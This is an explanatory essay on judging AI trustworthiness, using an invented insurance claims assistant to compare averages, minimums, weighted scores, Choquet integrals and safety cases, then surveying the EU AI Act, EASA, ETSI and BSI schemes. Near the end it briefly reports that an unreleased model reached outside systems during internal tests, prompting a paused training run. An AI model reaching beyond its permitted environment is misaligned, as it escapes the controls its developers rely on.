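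The model makes explanation easier than it is in practice by assuming that both sides are honest and want the explanation to succeed, and that the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. In other ways it makes explanation harder, because real listeners shorten the search by asking questions and saying what they already know. Truong and colleagues also conclude that more knowledgeable explainers have a harder task, but this depends on the number of shared concepts staying the same. A system with 3,000 concepts that shares ten of them needs about 273 attempts on average. If it shares 100, in proportion to its size, it needs about 30, hardly more than the smaller system.

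They infer that people will always have to accept some results on trust. They recommend basing that trust on independent verification and track records in particular fields, much as people rely on a calculator because it has always been right. Performance and verifiability therefore give people grounds for relying on a system, without which the conclusion would be alarming. They also warn that convincing but spurious explanations can lead people to trust language models when they shouldn't. If their argument is sound, it is a further reason not to make every use of AI depend on an explanation.

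### Independence, correlation and trade-offs

Two requirements are logically independent if a system can meet either one without the other, but they may still tend to occur together in the systems people build. In the Princeton study, for example, the six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable overall. An insurer could reasonably use that pattern to shortlist products, but it would still need to run stability tests on the product it buys, because that product may be an exception.

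A trade-off exists when a designer with particular data and methods can get more of one property only by accepting less of another. Bertsimas and Digalakis measured one between stability and accuracy. They grew many trees from resampled data, calculated how far each differed in structure from trees grown on an earlier batch, and kept those that no other tree beat on both properties. Choosing the most stable of these trees instead of the most accurate reduced the average structural distance by 38%, but it also lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.763. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

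The more stable trees had 22% fewer nodes, so in this comparison stability and readability improved together. Random forests gain stability, and usually accuracy, by combining many trees, but they are harder to read because nobody can follow all the trees at once. A designer who wants more stability therefore has to give up accuracy if she keeps to a single tree, or readability if she moves to a forest.

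## Combining the evidence into one judgement

The insurer now has four figures for its assistant, all invented for this example. The assistant's accuracy is 92%, and it decides 80% of claims correctly in all five runs. The adjuster catches 75% of its errors, and 62% of its decisions change when the named reason changes. The mean of the four figures is 77.25%.

A rival that scored 99, 99, 99 and 12 would have the same mean, which would hide both its strength and its weakness. An adjuster would much prefer the rival, because it is almost always right and she would catch nearly all of its rare errors. But its stated reasons would be almost useless. The insurer's own assistant changed 15% of its decisions when the adjuster altered facts it had not named, so 12% gives no sign that the rival's named facts matter.

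The four percentages also have different units. One point of accuracy is five claims in 500, while one point of the catch rate is less than half an error, because the assistant makes only 40 errors. The average weights the two equally, and it counts some failures twice, since a claim the assistant always gets wrong lowers both of the first two figures. The 75% depends as much on the adjuster as on the assistant, so the insurer could raise the average by hiring a more careful adjuster.

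The choice of statistic also changes the result, even when the evidence is the same. Of the decisions the adjuster accepts, 97.8% are right. If the insurer used that figure for verifiability instead of the catch rate, the mean would rise to about 83. If it kept the catch rate but subtracted the 15% control from the 62%, the mean would fall to 73.5.

### A minimum for each requirement

The simplest alternative is to keep the figures separate and set a minimum for each. The insurer first states how it will use the assistant, because the minimums depend on the use. It then chooses a measure for each requirement and sets the lowest value it could accept, based on the harm a failure would cause. It should do this before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to set each minimum just below the score. Finally, it compares each minimum with the lower end of the measure's confidence interval. These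 lower ends are about 89%, 76%, 60% and 52%.

A system that misses one minimum fails, however well it does on the others. This rule protects against the rival's useless explanations, but it can't rank two systems that both pass, and it treats a tiny shortfall like a huge one. Each extra test also makes an adequate system more likely to fail by chance. If four independent tests each wrongly fail an adequate system 5% of the time, about 19% of adequate systems will fail at least one.

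### Weighted scores

Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose partners include Thales and Valeo, wanted an overall score that reflects what the people concerned care about. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe its method in four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, from broad headings such as technology and ethics down to items that someone can assess.
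2. Choose a measure for each item at the bottom.
3. Convert every measurement to a scale on which 0 means that the property is absent and 1 means that it is completely satisfactory.
4. Combine the converted values into one.

In symbols,

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

where xᵢ is the measurement for attribute i, uᵢ converts it to the common scale, and F combines the results. F must never fall when an attribute improves.

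The third step removes the difference in units, but the choice of scale also strongly affects the outcome. Approving every claim could score 90%, so the insurer might reasonably treat 90% accuracy as 0 and 100% as 1, which turns the assistant's 92% into 0.2. If the scale starts at 0% accuracy, the same result becomes 0.92. Mattioli and colleagues recommend a procedure called MACBETH, which builds each scale from people's judgements of how much better one level is than another. This makes the choice explicit, though two groups may still choose differently.

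F is usually a weighted sum, in which a missing requirement costs only its own weight. With four equal weights, a system with three perfect scores and a zero gets 0.75. A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria don't interact, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each one alone. For two criteria, it is

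F = lower value + w × (higher value − lower value)

where w is the weight of the stronger criterion on its own. Suppose one system scores 0.6 on both criteria and another scores 1 and 0.2, so their averages are equal. If neither criterion is worth much without the other, w might be 0.2, and the uneven system gets 0.36. If either criterion is nearly enough by itself, w might be 0.8, and the uneven system gets 0.84. At w = 0, only the weaker score counts, and at w = 1, only the stronger one does.

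The insurer can therefore say exactly how far a strength may make up for a weakness. But somebody has to choose a weight for each group of requirements, and the number of weights grows quickly, from 14 for four requirements to 1,022 for ten. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described this last step as work in progress. It is also unclear what evidence would refute an overall score of 0.71, whereas a regulator can test the claim that 8% of decisions are wrong.

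### Assurance and safety cases

An assurance case replaces the formula with an argument. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular use and breaks it into narrower claims that would together establish it, until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems is still new.

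Suppose the insurer claims that, if an adjuster checks every decision, no more than 5% of customers will receive a wrong one. It could support this with four narrower claims:

1. The assistant decides at least 89% of claims correctly. The evidence is the test on 500 claims.
2. The adjuster catches at least 60% of its errors. The evidence is the 40 errors in that test.
3. She correctly decides the claims that she takes back from the assistant. Nobody has tested this.
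4. Future claims will resemble the past ones, and she will check as carefully when she has a long queue. The insurer assumes this and plans to monitor it.

If all four claims hold, at most 11% of the assistant's decisions are wrong and she misses at most 40% of those, so at most about 4.4% of customers get a wrong decision. The evidence therefore supports a limit of 5% but not 3%, even though the best estimate is 2%. An auditor can also see immediately that the third claim needs a test.

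In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define assurance as a rational justification for believing that harmful behaviour will be very rare, such as no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can't justify belief in such a low rate, so engineers of critical systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

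Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with guards, simpler components that check or restrict what it does. The program that looks up every cited clause is one such guard. The insurer can then make a strong claim about the whole assistant from weak assumptions about the model. But some guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to see the other vehicles, and a guard against wrong decisions about water damage would have to understand the customer's letter. They accept that developers will then also need evidence about the AI components.

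In an assurance case, a strength makes up for a weakness only if the argument includes an explanation of how. The adjuster's check makes up for some of the assistant's errors because it stops them from reaching customers. But high accuracy doesn't make up for false reasons in a rejection letter, because a customer deciding whether to appeal can't tell from it what went wrong with her claim.

People may write the argument for a system's trustworthiness to support a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and so had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A required minimum is harder to argue around. An insurer could use both, setting minimums for failures that strengths elsewhere can't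 offset and relying on an argument for the rest.

| Method | Effect of a missing requirement | Whether another strength can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | lowers the score by its share | always |
| Minimums | the system fails | never |
| Weighted sum | lowers the score by its weight | always, at a fixed rate |
| Choquet integral | depends on the weights of the groups | as far as those weights allow |
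| Assurance case | leaves part of the argument unsupported | only with a reason and evidence |

### Two uses of the assistant

Suppose the insurer considers two uses, one where an adjuster checks every decision before it goes out and one where nobody does. The insurer compares the lower ends of the intervals with the minimums below, which are invented.

| Measure | Score | Lower end | Minimum if she checks every decision | Minimum if nobody checks |
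|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 92% | 89% | 85% (met) | 97% (not met) |
| Right in all five runs | 80% | 76% | none | 95% (not met) |
| Errors caught | 75% | 60% | 50% (met) | does not apply |
| Decisions that follow the named reason | 62% | 52% | none | 90% (not met) |

The assistant passes for the first use, although about ten wrong decisions in 500 would still reach customers. This use needs no minimum for stability, because the adjuster judges each decision separately and it matters little to her whether another run would have gone differently. She also relies on the clause rather than the assistant's explanation.

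Without her, that number rises to 40. Her catch rate no longer applies, and the insurer instead needs records good enough to reconstruct any decision a customer disputes. Customers with rejected claims would depend entirely on reasons that are often wrong. The assistant fails all three minimums that still apply.

The rival with the same mean does better. If the insurer tested it on as many claims, the lower end for its 99% scores on accuracy and stability would be 97.7%, enough for either use. It fails the second use only because of its explanations. The insurer could avoid that problem without changing the model by letting the rival pay claims automatically and having an adjuster decide and explain every rejection. (The rival's 99% catch rate would need more evidence, though, since it makes only five errors in 500 claims. To measure it, the insurer would have to plant a few hundred errors.)

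As a middle course with the insurer's own assistant, the adjuster could check only the 100 claims with lower stated confidence. If she caught 75% of the 20 errors among them, 25 wrong decisions in 500 would reach customers, and she would read a fifth as many clauses as if she checked all 500.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction for the AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without that verification, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, the assistant would still need testing despite the adjuster's check, because she reads only one clause and misses a quarter of the errors.

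### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns such requirements into legal duties, the strictest of which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The Act sets no figure, so providers must justify what is appropriate for the system's intended purpose.

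Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organizations that use a system to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 covers most kinds of listed high-risk system. If a decision based on one of them has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An accurate account of the official reasons might satisfy that wording without revealing everything that influenced the model, so Article 86 does not clearly require the explanation to be faithful.

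The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has moved that date to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

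Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail, but some are still drafts. The European standard described in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, was open for public comment until 11 November 2026. The insurer's assistant may not be subject to these duties anyway, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims for burst pipes.

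### What assessors ask for

In November 2025 EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and could later apply to other parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA wants evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared range of conditions, and this evidence includes robustness tests and data controls. It also wants explanations suited to the context, and warns that merely having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The amount of evidence should increase with the risk and with how heavily people rely on the system. EASA adds that its themes work best when regulators consider them together, which makes its approach more like an assurance case than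 a checklist.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) takes the opposite approach and lists properties one by one, with a definition and usually a metric for each. The metric for a model's correctness is accuracy, and the metric for repeatability is the standard deviation of repeated measurements. Robustness is tested with deliberate errors and simulated attacks. For traceability, the report instead lists good practices such as logging and periodic audits, which leave records but do not produce a score.

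Its treatment of explainability is weaker. The suggested metric estimates how relevant a piece of information is to a set of standard questions, so a fluent but false explanation could score well. For interpretability, the list refers readers to LIME, which produces explanations but doesn't test them. Several properties have no metric, including observability, which is how well someone can infer a system's internal states from its outputs.

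Both approaches must handle systems that change after assessment. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards organization, replaces the occasional audit with a repeated cycle. The provider turns each requirement into a metric with a unit, a measurement frequency, and a threshold that it must justify by the system's intended use. Software then collects the evidence and compares it with the thresholds. A new cycle starts on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, or after a warning such as a fall in performance. A system whose results meet the thresholds receives a conformity status, which is withdrawn or adjusted if later results fall short.

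This would suit an insurer that rents its model, because the specification also lets a supplier's results be used in the customer's assessment. But frequent measurement needs careful thresholds. Suppose the insurer checks 100 claims a week and requires at least 90 correct decisions. An assistant whose true accuracy stayed at 92% would miss the threshold in about 18% of weeks, losing its status roughly nine times a year without having changed. ETSI requires assessors to identify sources of uncertainty, including variation in the AI system itself, and recommends that they quantify or document that variation. A sensible threshold would allow for this variation.

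ETSI's specification requires every assessment to cover bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Explainability is not among these required dimensions, although ETSI's *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026) lists it among the quality criteria in a separate report on testing. The provider may carry out the whole assessment itself, but this would do little to persuade a customer who already distrusts the provider. An outside assessor can instead examine the results and evidence, or a certification body can use them to issue a certificate.

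Independent assessors increasingly sell this service. Biometric Update describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. One tests applications built on language models for qualities such as correct answers, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. It rightly tests the finished application, with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, because a harness can change a score a lot. However, none of those measures shows whether the application gives the same answer twice, since factual consistency normally means agreement with a source.

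BSI's second scheme examines how well a company identifies and controls a product's risks. Its certificate is evidence of good risk management, which a company could achieve even with an inaccurate assistant by having people check everything the assistant does. The third scheme prepares providers of high-risk biometric systems for the assessment that the Act may require. BSI (2026) obtained temporary Dutch accreditation for such work in March, but by October it still lacked the EU designation needed to issue the formal certificate. Anyone shown a certificate should therefore ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, and whether a regulator recognizes the result.

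In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which would move some of the argument much earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) had already set out the company's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

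A case made before training can't include tests of the finished model. It has to rely on evidence about earlier models, forecasts of what the new one will be able to do, and the strength of the barriers around the training system. Verifiability matters more than performance here, because outsiders would need to confirm that the barriers work and that the developer will stop if the forecasts prove wrong. Both claims are harder to support for a more capable model.

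The table shows which requirements these schemes measure and which they mainly document. It omits OpenAI's proposal because the content of a safety case depends on the claim it makes.

| Scheme | Performance | Stability | Verifiability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | measured and declared by the provider | robustness and consistency required | documented in logs and technical files | information for users, and a right to an explanation |
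| EASA | measured | measured through robustness tests | documented, with access for authorities | information suited to the context |
| European Defence Agency | measured | measured | mostly documented | relevance measured, but not faithfulness |
| ETSI | measured | robustness measured, variation measured or documented | documented in stored evidence | optional |
| BSI, language-model test | measured | not among the listed measures | not among the listed measures | not among the listed measures |
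| BSI, risk management | documented as a risk | documented as a risk | documented | documented where it is a risk |

Performance has the most settled measures, while explainability is mostly covered by documents that a provider has to supply. An insurer could meet ETSI's required dimensions and do well in BSI's language-model test without ever changing a fact that its assistant had named as decisive to see whether the answer changes. If the insurer wants to send the assistant's reasons to customers, it will have to add that test and set the minimum acceptable result itself.
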